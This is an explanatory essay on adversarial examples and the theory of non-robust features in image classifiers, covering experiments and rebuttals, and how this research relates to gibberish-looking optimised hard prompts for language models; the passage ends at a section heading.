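# Non-robust features and optimised prompts that humans can read but not understand

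## Classifiers, adversarial examples and prompts

A prompt is text given to a language model along with an input, to steer what the model does with that input. People usually write prompts by hand, but a computer can also search for them by trying strings of words and keeping whichever string scores best on a task. The strings it finds are often strange. In *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether the sentence "Our friends won't buy this analysis, let alone the next one we propose" was acceptable English, and it wrongly answered "unacceptable". When they put twelve words from their search in front of the sentence ("as time game second family group company take full at way only"), the model answered correctly.

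Those words are all ordinary, but together they mean nothing. To explain how such a string could help, Diao and colleagues cited earlier work on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) had found that these classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the right label but make no sense to people, and that these patterns alone are enough to train a classifier that works on ordinary images. Diao and colleagues reasoned that a meaningless prompt can be useful to a network in the same way, and that forcing prompts to make sense may remove the useful part.

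The older finding may not be a good precedent for the newer one, because it concerns what a network learns from images during training, while the newer one concerns words found by a search and used as input to a model that is already trained.

### Classifiers and what training rewards

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a list of animals. A modern image classifier is a neural network, in which a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines which label each input gets. Training starts from random weights. It runs labelled examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that is high when the network gives the correct labels low scores), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

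The loss does not depend on how the network arrived at its label. Suppose that every cat in a collection came from a camera that left a faint grid in one corner. A network that looked only for the grid would do perfectly on that collection, and on any new pictures from the same camera. A person would call this cheating. But as Ilyas and colleagues point out, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural a clue to a classifier than anything else that predicts the label equally well.

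### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model misclassifies it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a network mislabel an image by adding a barely perceptible change, computed to maximise the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the effect was not specific to one training run.

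In the best-known case, a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a slight change to the pixels. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), human eyes cannot tell the two pictures apart. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) says the change is too small for a standard 8-bit image file to store. The same paper says that a change need not be invisible to count as adversarial, as long as it is deliberate and causes a mistake.

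How can so little do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe and an explanation. The recipe is to work out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and then to move every value by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

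Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss and η the change to add. The recipe works mostly because many negligible changes add up to a large one. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, the recipe shifts the total by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the shift is 10.5, which may be enough to change the label even though no single pixel has changed visibly.

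Goodfellow and colleagues also tried this on a very simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The pattern they added was the most damaging one possible for this model at that size, yet they remark that a human observer would not readily see any connection between it and the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Adversarial examples alone do not show that the network knows something about 3s and 7s that people do not. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, they exist even in image networks with random weights, at a distance from the original image that is close to the smallest possible. A single step of the usual training calculation, applied to the image instead of the weights, will find one. A random network has learned nothing from data, so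 fragility can come from the shape of the function alone. Ilyas and colleagues therefore needed further experiments to support their stronger claim, that trained networks are fragile in large part because they use "non-robust features". These are patterns that do go with the correct label across the data, but whose link to it can be broken or reversed by a small, well-chosen change.

### Tokens, language models and perplexity

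Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may split into several, so a fragment like "philanthrop" can be a token. Models such as GPT and Claude read text from left to right and assign every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that appear in much of the research on prompt search, are masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. The difference matters little here because both kinds of model produce probabilities for the token that belongs in a gap.

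The same probabilities give a measure of how natural a text looks to a model. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity, for a text of t tokens, as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where the p inside the sum is the probability that the model gave to each token in view of the tokens before it. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model had been guessing among twenty equally likely continuations at each step. Low perplexity means that the text reads, to the model, like text it expects. A prompt with low perplexity is a fluent prompt. Twelve unrelated words in a row will normally have a high perplexity, however common each of them is. Fluency is also a narrow virtue: "The cat sat on the mat" is perfectly fluent and has nothing to do with judging film reviews.

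Perplexity depends on how the model splits text into tokens and on how much preceding text it is given. In Hugging Face's demonstration, one model's perplexity on the same text is 19.44 or 16.44, depending on the amount of preceding text. Perplexity is also not well defined for masked models such as BERT, so a researcher who searches for prompts with RoBERTa has to use another model to measure their fluency.

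### How a prompted model classifies text

A model that predicts words can be used as a classifier if the task is phrased so that the next word is the answer. Jurafsky and Martin use the prompt 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:' and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable word determines the class. Words that stand for classes in this way are called label words. For film reviews, the handwritten template in Diao and colleagues' paper puts "It was" and a blank after the review, with "great" and "terrible" as the label words.

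In an example with invented numbers, the positive review "I laughed until the credits and I still don't know why" is followed by "It was". The model then assigns a probability of 0.04 to "great" and 0.05 to "terrible". The procedure ignores the remaining 0.91, which is spread over "weird", "fun" and thousands of other tokens. It wrongly labels the review negative because 0.05 is larger than 0.04. Adding prompt text in front of the review might move "great" to 0.06 and "terrible" to 0.03, which would change the label to positive. Dividing both probabilities by ten would not change the label in either case, because the procedure only checks which is larger.

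So a prompt can correct an answer without adding anything a person would recognise as information about the review. It only has to change which of two words is more likely. It might do this by making the model respond better to what the reviewer wrote, or by making "great" more likely after any text. The second effect would correct the answer for this review but also make the model misclassify some negative ones. We can't tell which effect occurred from a single corrected example, such as the sentence about the friends and the analysis.

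The examples so far are zero-shot, meaning that the model gets the task and the input but no solved cases. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also contains some labelled examples, which Jurafsky and Martin call demonstrations. Neither method changes the model's weights. Demonstrations seem to work mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer, and even demonstrations with wrong answers can improve results. "Few-shot" has a second use in this literature. Diao and colleagues describe their setting as few-shot because their search had only a few labelled examples to learn from, typically 16 per class. The resulting prompt contained no demonstrations.

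### Hard prompts, soft prompts and the search for them

A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. A prompt can therefore be either hard or soft. A hard prompt consists of real tokens, so anyone can print it and type it into another model. A soft prompt consists of vectors that the search can set to any values, whether or not they match a token in the vocabulary. Soft prompts are easier to optimise because the search can adjust each number gradually, just as training adjusts weights. But they are hard for people to interpret, and Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *RLPROMPT* that they do not work with other language models. They also cannot be used with commercial services that accept only text. The puzzle of prompts that people can read but not understand arises only for hard prompts, because soft prompts are not text.

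Deng and colleagues state the search for a hard prompt as a maximisation:

$$\max_{z \in V^T} R(y_{LM}(z, x))$$

The goal is to find the string z of T tokens from the vocabulary V for which the model's output on the input x has the highest score R. For classification, R can simply be agreement with the correct labels. Trying every string is infeasible, since even a shortlist of 100 candidate words allows 10²⁴ different strings of twelve. Practical methods therefore repeatedly propose candidate prompts, score each on labelled examples, and keep the best as the basis for new candidates.

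Choosing the score takes as much thought as choosing how to propose prompts. Deng and colleagues warn that a search that rewards only a high probability for the correct label may settle on prompts that push the model towards one class for every input. This is the second possibility in the invented review above. Their own score adds a large bonus for each example the model classifies correctly.

*AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method of this kind, the one that made gibberish prompts familiar. The method, AutoPrompt, starts with placeholders where the prompt words will go. At each step, it uses the model's gradients, which also drive training and the panda attack, to estimate which replacement tokens would most raise the probability of the correct labels. It tests the top candidates (between 10 and 100) on a separate batch of examples and keeps the best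 one. After many rounds, it returns the prompt that did best on held-out data. The paper then measures that prompt's final accuracy on a further test set.

The best prompt for classifying film reviews with RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed between the review and the blank. It reached 91.4% accuracy on the test set. A prompt the researchers had written beforehand, "this movie was", reached 85.2%. With BERT the gap was wider, 82.3% against 63.2%. Part of the gain may come from the label words rather than the odd prompt words, because AutoPrompt also picked its own label words and could use several for each class, adding up their probabilities. Using three label words per class instead of one raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the development data by about ten percentage points. Some label words were as odd as the prompts. One set for positive reviews was "partnership",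 "extraordinary" and the word fragment "bla".

Shin and colleagues conceded that their prompts are harder to interpret than ones people write, but some were still partly meaningful. For the question of which position an athlete plays, the search produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is not a sentence but is plainly about sport.

The loop is still in use, but a language model now proposes the prompts. In the version that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the model writes new prompts that resemble the best ones so far. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), a model reads the examples on which the current prompt failed and revises the instructions. This runs for at most three rounds, with half of the 100 to 300 examples reserved for choosing among the revisions. Most of the recent methods that *Explore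 More, Validate Less* (2026) reviews also search over instructions in natural language. Prompts from these methods usually read as sensible English because a language model wrote them. AutoPrompt swapped single tokens and scored the result on the labels alone, so its search did not favour prompts that made sense.

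## Non-robust features: the account of Ilyas et al.

Training an image classifier, like AutoPrompt's search, rewards only correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues based their theory of adversarial examples on this point. In their theory, networks learn non-robust features because these improve accuracy, and an attacker can then fool the networks by reversing those features.

To test the idea, Ilyas et al. needed a definition that separates non-robust features from robust ones, and training images in which only the non-robust features could help a model predict the label.

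### Definitions

The definitions cover the simplest case, where each image x has a label y of +1 or −1 (cat or dog, for example). A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. The brightness of the top left pixel is a feature, and so is furriness, if someone can write it down as a calculation. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would seem to make it ten times as informative.

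A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$$

where the left side is an average over the images and labels in the data distribution D. The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a high average means that the feature tends to point the right way. A feature that reliably points the wrong way is just as good, because a classifier can flip its sign.

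A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it stays useful after an adversary has done its worst:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the adversary may make to the image, typically all changes below a certain size, and "inf" selects the change that most reduces the feature's agreement with the correct label. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ, even γ = 0. The worst allowed changes push its average correlation with the correct label below zero, so on balance it points to the wrong label.

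These formulas don't mention people, but human perception matters to the choice of Δ, which researchers fill with changes that a viewer would not notice. If such a change flips a feature, nobody looking at the picture can have been relying on that feature. This is why the paper's abstract calls non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". However, an incomprehensible feature need not be brittle. A pattern could baffle everyone and still survive every small change, and the definition would then count it as robust.

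### What training for accuracy rewards

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \cdot f(x)\Big)$$

In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the last layer but one, which the final layer combines in this way. The simplest loss is the negative of the average agreement between this sum and the label. Multiplied out, it is

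$$-\,b\,\mathbb{E}[y] \;-\; \sum_{f} w_f\, \mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$$

The loss depends on each feature only through E[y·f(x)], which is the feature's usefulness. It does not include the feature's behaviour under attack, so nothing in it favours a robust feature over an equally useful non-robust one. The losses used in practice are more complicated, but they too depend only on the unaltered images.

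Anyone who wants robustness has to change the loss. The usual method, adversarial training, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where L is the loss on a single image.

At each step, the procedure finds the change to each training image that increases the loss the most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. Relying on features that the adversary can reverse now increases the loss, so the network learns not to use them. A robust model is a network trained this way, and a standard model is one trained on unaltered images.

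### A toy example

A feature can be very accurate and still easy to reverse. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a small mathematical model. Suppose that an input consists of 100 numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and variance 1, where y is the label, either +1 or −1. The sign of any one number matches the label only about 58% of the time. But the sum of all 100 has mean 20y and variance 100, so its standard deviation is 10. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right about 97.7% of the time.

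If an adversary now shifts every number by 0.4 against the label, each mean becomes −0.2y and the mean of the sum becomes −20y, so accuracy falls to about 2.3%. No individual shift would stand out, because 0.4 is less than half the standard deviation of the noise. With more numbers, the shift can be smaller still. With 10,000 numbers of mean 0.02y, the sum is exactly as accurate before the attack, and a shift of only 0.04 lowers accuracy to the same 2.3% or so. Images have thousands of pixel values, so the case with more numbers is the relevant one.

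Next, add a separate number that equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. A shift of 0.4 can shrink it to 0.6 or −0.6 but can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this number is right 95% of the time, with or without the adversary. By the definitions above, the number's usefulness is 0.9 and the adversary can lower it only to 0.5, so it is a robust feature. The sum, once scaled to unit variance, has a usefulness of about 0.89, which the adversary can lower to about −0.89.

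For accuracy alone, the sum is the better choice, and combining it with the separate number raises accuracy to about 99.2%. But Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this setting, any classifier that is right at least 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under this attack. More data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness lies in the distribution itself.

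### Removing non-robust features from the images

The features in real photographs are not labelled, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to identify and edit them. They used photographs from CIFAR-10, which has small colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which has larger pictures in nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. Their main network was a ResNet-50, a common design for image classification.

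Ilyas et al. first set out to build a "robustified" training set, in which only robust features would predict the label. They used adversarial training to get a network that relied on robust features. Then they took a training image, say of a frog, and picked another at random, say of a truck. They adjusted the truck image's pixels in 1,000 small steps until the robust network's second-to-last layer gave almost the same outputs for it as for the frog. They labelled the result "frog", and repeated the process for every image in the original training set.

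In the new set, the features the robust network uses agree with the labels. Everything else in each picture comes from a randomly chosen image, so on average it carries no information about the label. As a control, Ilyas et al. repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one, so the control images should keep the non-robust features too.

They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way, without any adversary, and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

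| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each one by about 0.009, or roughly two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

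Ordinary training on the robustified images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. The training method was unchanged, so the fragility of ordinary networks must depend partly on the images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) later used this result to argue against explanations based on a single ingredient of training, such as the architecture or the optimiser, because the same ingredients had produced a fairly robust network here.

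The control images went through the same processing and produced no robustness, so heavy processing alone does not explain the effect. To check that the images that did produce robustness were not simply a coded copy of the first network's weights, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of other designs on them and got the same results. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the 48% robust accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

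Still, 48.20% is far below the 82.48% from adversarial training. Part of the gap comes from the move back to ordinary pictures. Under the weaker attack, a network trained on robustified images got 77% on those same images, 62% on new robustified images and 48% on the original test images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) also found that robustified sets still contain non-robust features. In its replication, which used a different and harsher attack, ordinary training on robustified images gave 2.0% accuracy under attack, against 61.6% for adversarial training. So the experiment supports a link between the features in the images and the fragility of the network, but it does not cleanly separate robust from non-robust features.

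The control's images mostly look like the random pictures the procedure started from, so a typical image labelled "frog" might look like a truck. A network trained on them nevertheless classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

For the other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues left each picture looking the same and changed its label. They first trained a standard network. For each training image x, they chose a new target class t, and then looked for the nearby image that this network would most confidently assign to t:

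$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\leq\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

L_C is the loss of the standard network, and ε is the largest change allowed, which was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. This is an ordinary adversarial attack. The unusual step was to store the altered picture with t as its correct label. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a picture of a dog that is changed imperceptibly towards "cat" and then labelled "cat". Only its non-robust features match the new label, because its robust features are still a dog's.

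They did this for the whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and new labels, and tested it on the original test images with their true labels.

They made two versions, which differ in how they chose t. In one, t was a random class. In the other, t followed a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that all dogs became cats, all cats became frogs, and so on. These were the accuracies on the original test images:

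| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that guessed at random among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would get 10%. The comparison is less simple for Restricted ImageNet, because 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories in it are dogs, so a network could raise its accuracy by favouring the answer "dog". But training on either altered set would not produce that bias, because the random labels are spread evenly over the nine groups and the fixed rule gives every dog picture a label other than "dog".

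The two versions test slightly different things. With random labels, the visible content of a picture has nothing to do with its label, so a network loses nothing by ignoring it. But the network may still learn from robust features as well as non-robust ones, because the attack can shift robust features slightly towards the new label. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose the attack can move it by 0.1. Among the pictures randomly labelled "cat", half are cats, which the attack moves up to 1.1, and half are dogs, which it moves up to −0.9, so the average is 0.1. Among the pictures labelled "dog", the average is −0.1. The feature is now weakly correlated with the labels, and a network could learn from it. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that such correlations could account for at least 23.5 of the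 88 points of accuracy in the random version.

The fixed rule closes this loophole. Every picture labelled "cat" in the two-class example is now a dog, with a value of −0.9, and every picture labelled "dog" is a cat, with a value of 0.9. The nudge is too small to make up for the wrong starting value. Anyone who learned from the visible content of these pictures would conclude that "cat" means a dog, and would get every test image wrong. A network that scores well on the original test images must therefore have learned mostly from what the attack added, even though the same pictures contained a simpler-looking rule that fits the training labels perfectly. This makes 43.7% the more impressive of the two CIFAR-10 results, although it is the lower one.

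Ilyas and colleagues measured how far the network had also learned the wrong rule. They relabelled the test images by the same fixed rule and tested the network again. Its predictions matched the shifted labels on 16.2% of the images and the true labels on 43.7%. When they made the training set with a robust network's adversarial examples instead, the new network's predictions matched the shifted labels on 65.5% of the images and the true labels on 5.8%. The attack on the robust network had added no strong non-robust features, and the new network learned what a person would have learned. So the useful signal comes specifically from attacks on standard networks.

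They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images that other researchers had collected to see whether CIFAR-10 results hold up. Accuracy was 55% for the random version and 44% for the fixed rule. Crawford's group repeated both versions and got similar results. *Wide Two-Layer Networks Can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano et al., 2024) proves that, for one simple type of network, the perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to learn from.

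Engstrom and colleagues explain why this counts against the older view that adversarial examples are mere defects by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, a network happens to be oversensitive to some direction in the space of images that has no bearing on real cats and dogs. An attacker could exploit that direction just as easily as a meaningful one, but a new network trained on the attacker's pictures would learn to rely on it too, and would then fail on ordinary photographs. In the second, the attacker exploits directions that do distinguish real cats from real dogs, so the new network does well on ordinary photographs. The experiment's result matched the second world. This does not show that every adversarial example works this way, and they say explicitly that some may well be defects.

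The fixed rule also makes up for a weakness in the definitions. Suppose a robust, useful feature, such as the shape of an animal's ears, is added to a number that is unrelated to the label and easy for an adversary to change. The sum is useful because of the ears, but an adversary can reverse it by changing the number. It therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although people can see everything useful in it. If standard networks relied only on such mixtures, an attack would change the number and leave the ears alone. Under the fixed rule, the ears would then be paired with the wrong label, and the new network would fail on the test images. It did not fail, so Ilyas and colleagues conclude that their experiments show something stronger than their definitions can express.

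Non-robust features alone are enough for 43.7% or 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network, which can use both robust and non-robust features, reaches 95.3%, but the experiment does not measure how much of that accuracy depends on the non-robust ones.

### Transfer between networks

If non-robust features belong to the data, different networks trained on similar data should learn similar ones. A change that reverses a feature for one network will then reverse it for another. That would explain transfer, the earlier observation that adversarial examples made with one network often fool others. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that transfer follows from their toy model. Every accurate classifier in that model has to use the 100 weak numbers, so the same shift fools all of them.

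Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation with five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed-rule dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50, and recorded its accuracy on the original test images to measure how well it can pick up the non-robust features that the ResNet-50 uses. They also trained the same designs on normal data and counted how often adversarial examples made with the ResNet-50 fooled them. These examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the fixed-rule dataset.

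Five designs is a small sample, and transfer is easy to mismeasure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that a large enough change can lower the accuracy of many networks simply by degrading the image, even if the networks share no weakness. Ilyas et al. partly address this in their appendix. They found the same pattern when they counted a transferred example as a success only if the second network gave the specific wrong label the attack targeted, which general degradation would rarely cause.

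Later work also suggests that a shared design is not the main reason adversarial examples transfer between networks. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, examples can transfer poorly between two networks of the same design if only one is robust, while robust networks of different designs can share weaknesses. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples made with adversarially trained networks transfer unusually well, including to different designs. Both results fit the idea that transfer depends on which features two networks have in common, since the training method strongly affects which features a network learns. They also show that adversarially trained networks still share weaknesses an attacker can use.

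### Two notions of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a mathematical case in which they could calculate the vulnerability exactly. Inputs of class y come from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, a matrix that records how widely the data spread in each direction. The best guess for the class of an input x is then

$$\mathrm{sign}(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu)$$

The inverse of Σ gives a large weight to directions in which the data vary little. In effect, the classifier uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the data's spread. The adversary is limited in Euclidean distance, which weights all directions equally. Non-robust features exist in directions where a small Euclidean step can be large compared with the spread of the data.

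An example with two coordinates and invented numbers shows the effect. The first coordinate has mean 3y and standard deviation 3, so it separates the classes visibly but not very reliably. The second has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05, so it separates them well, but on a very small scale. The formula gives the first a weight of about 0.33 and the second a weight of 40, and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. A change of 0.2 barely affects the first coordinate but is four standard deviations of the second, so an adversary with that budget reduces accuracy to about 9%.

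For a given total amount of variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions, because the two measures of distance then agree. Adversarial training brings them closer together by other means. It leaves the learned means as they were but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

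where I is the identity matrix, and λ gets smaller as the adversary gets stronger. The classifier then acts as if the data were noisier than they are, above all in the directions where they vary least. With λ = 20, which corresponds to a budget of about 0.2 in the example, the second weight drops from 40 to 1.6. The new classifier is right about 88% of the time on ordinary inputs and about 80% under attack.

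Robustness does not always require a loss of accuracy. Ilyas et al. also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training produces a fragile one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a different geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They write that researchers have still not agreed on why adversarial examples exist, and propose that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class extends in so many directions that every image lies close to it.

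### Explanations of what a model does

A common way to explain a classifier's answer is to draw a picture of the gradient, which marks the pixels whose change would affect the answer most. For standard networks, these pictures often look like noise, which the theory would explain. In the two-coordinate example, the gradient is the pair of weights, 0.33 and 40, so it points almost entirely along the second coordinate, while the visible difference between the classes lies along the first. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class means is about 88 degrees. Adversarial training reduces it to about 76 degrees, consistent with what Tsipras and colleagues saw in real networks, where the gradients of robust models look much more like the objects in the input images.

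Ilyas and colleagues argue that cleaning up a noisy explanation, for instance by smoothing it or requiring it to look natural, hides features that the model uses. If a network classifies a picture as a cat because of a pattern that no one can see, an accurate explanation has to include that pattern, and people will not understand it. An explanation that mentions only the ears and whiskers will make sense to people but misdescribe the network. They conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to humans and faithful to the model. In their view, making models explainable requires building human expectations into training. They argued for this conclusion about explanations but did not test it experimentally, and it holds only to the extent that a given model relies on such features.

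## Whether non-robust features are real and meaningless to humans

Diao and colleagues' argument about prompts starts from the claim that networks gain accuracy from patterns that make no sense to people. For image classifiers, this claim requires that non-robust features help the network classify pictures it has never seen, and that people cannot make sense of those features. Researchers have challenged both parts. In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several of these challenges as comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, along with their replies.

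### Do the features generalise?

The main evidence that they do is the experiment with images that look mislabelled. To estimate how much robust features had contributed to its results, Goh took ten simple features from an adversarially trained linear classifier, whose robustness can be calculated exactly, and trained a new classifier that could use nothing else. With the random labels, it got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the Restricted ImageNet result. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3%.)

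Goh's classifier scored only 6.81%, worse than guessing, when the labels followed a fixed rule. The robust features misled it, as Engstrom and colleagues intended when they designed that version. Ten linear features are a small sample, and a deeper network might find traces that they miss, but those traces would still have to outweigh the visible content of the pictures.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran made adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. A standard attack changes an image x to lower the loss L(f, x, t), where f is the network under attack and t is the wrong class. Nakkiran added a second term:

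$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

Here y is the correct class, and the average runs over ten other networks f_i trained on the same task. The attack now has to fool f while the other ten still give the right answer. For example, the second term discourages making a picture of a dog bluer to get the answer "plane", because the added blue would push the other networks towards "plane" too.

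Nakkiran's attack fooled f about 99% of the time, almost as often as the standard one. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack used to alter the images | Success against a new network | New network's accuracy on true labels | New network's accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, total size 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total size 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
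| Standard, each value changed by at most 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, each value changed by at most 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the new network learned the same wrong rule that a person would have learned from the pictures. So adversarial examples can be merely defects of one network, and a network can have many such defects alongside its useful non-robust features.

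Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result, since they allow that some adversarial examples are defects, but replied that fixing defects will not remove the rest. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between networks or help a new network learn, which is what their theory predicts if both effects come from features that networks share. I think the reply succeeds, but the table only partly supports another of their claims, that networks trained on the fixed-rule set generalise better from the non-robust features than from the robust ones. That holds for the standard attack in the first row but not for the one in the third, where the new network matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones, so the strength of the effect depends on the attack.

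Nakkiran also questioned whether fragility has to come from the data. In a toy problem, the images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule separates black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where the two colours are 2 apart. But after a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of their labels, changes of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image. The fragility came from memorising the wrong labels, and stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

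A related complaint is that the definition of a non-robust feature lets any function count as a feature. One can therefore take a robust feature and change its values only at points that an attacker can reach but no real image occupies. The new function agrees with the old one on every real image, but an attacker can reverse its output. Nakkiran concludes that every dataset has non-robust features under this definition, so we learn nothing about the data from their existence. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but the relabelling experiment does not depend on that definition.

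### Learning from a network's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when nobody has altered the images. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, which gave 63.1% accuracy on the test images. He then had this network label the training images, kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, and trained a new network on them with those wrong labels. The new network classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

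Wallace explains this as distillation, in which one network learns what another has learned by training on its outputs. Even a network's mistakes carry information about it. In a more extreme case, Wallace trained a network to classify handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels then classified 91.04% of handwritten digits correctly. On this view, training on the altered images of Ilyas and colleagues is another way to copy a network, and the alterations are not needed for learning.

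Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had already proposed that features are copied from one network to another. Suppose a half-trained network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so labels a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on such mistakes will learn the same association, which helps it recognise real photographs of frogs. Engstrom and colleagues also noted that the first network labels Nakkiran's altered images just as consistently, yet a new network trained on them learns almost nothing, so consistent labels alone are not enough to train a new network.

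Both sides can be right. Wallace's experiment with a model's mistakes shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without invisible patterns, since anyone can see a green background. But this does not undermine the fixed-rule experiment, where the visible content consistently points to the wrong class. Distillation describes how the useful information gets into the second network, but not what that information is. The test on new photographs shows that some of it applies beyond the training set.

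### Are they useful under other ways of training?

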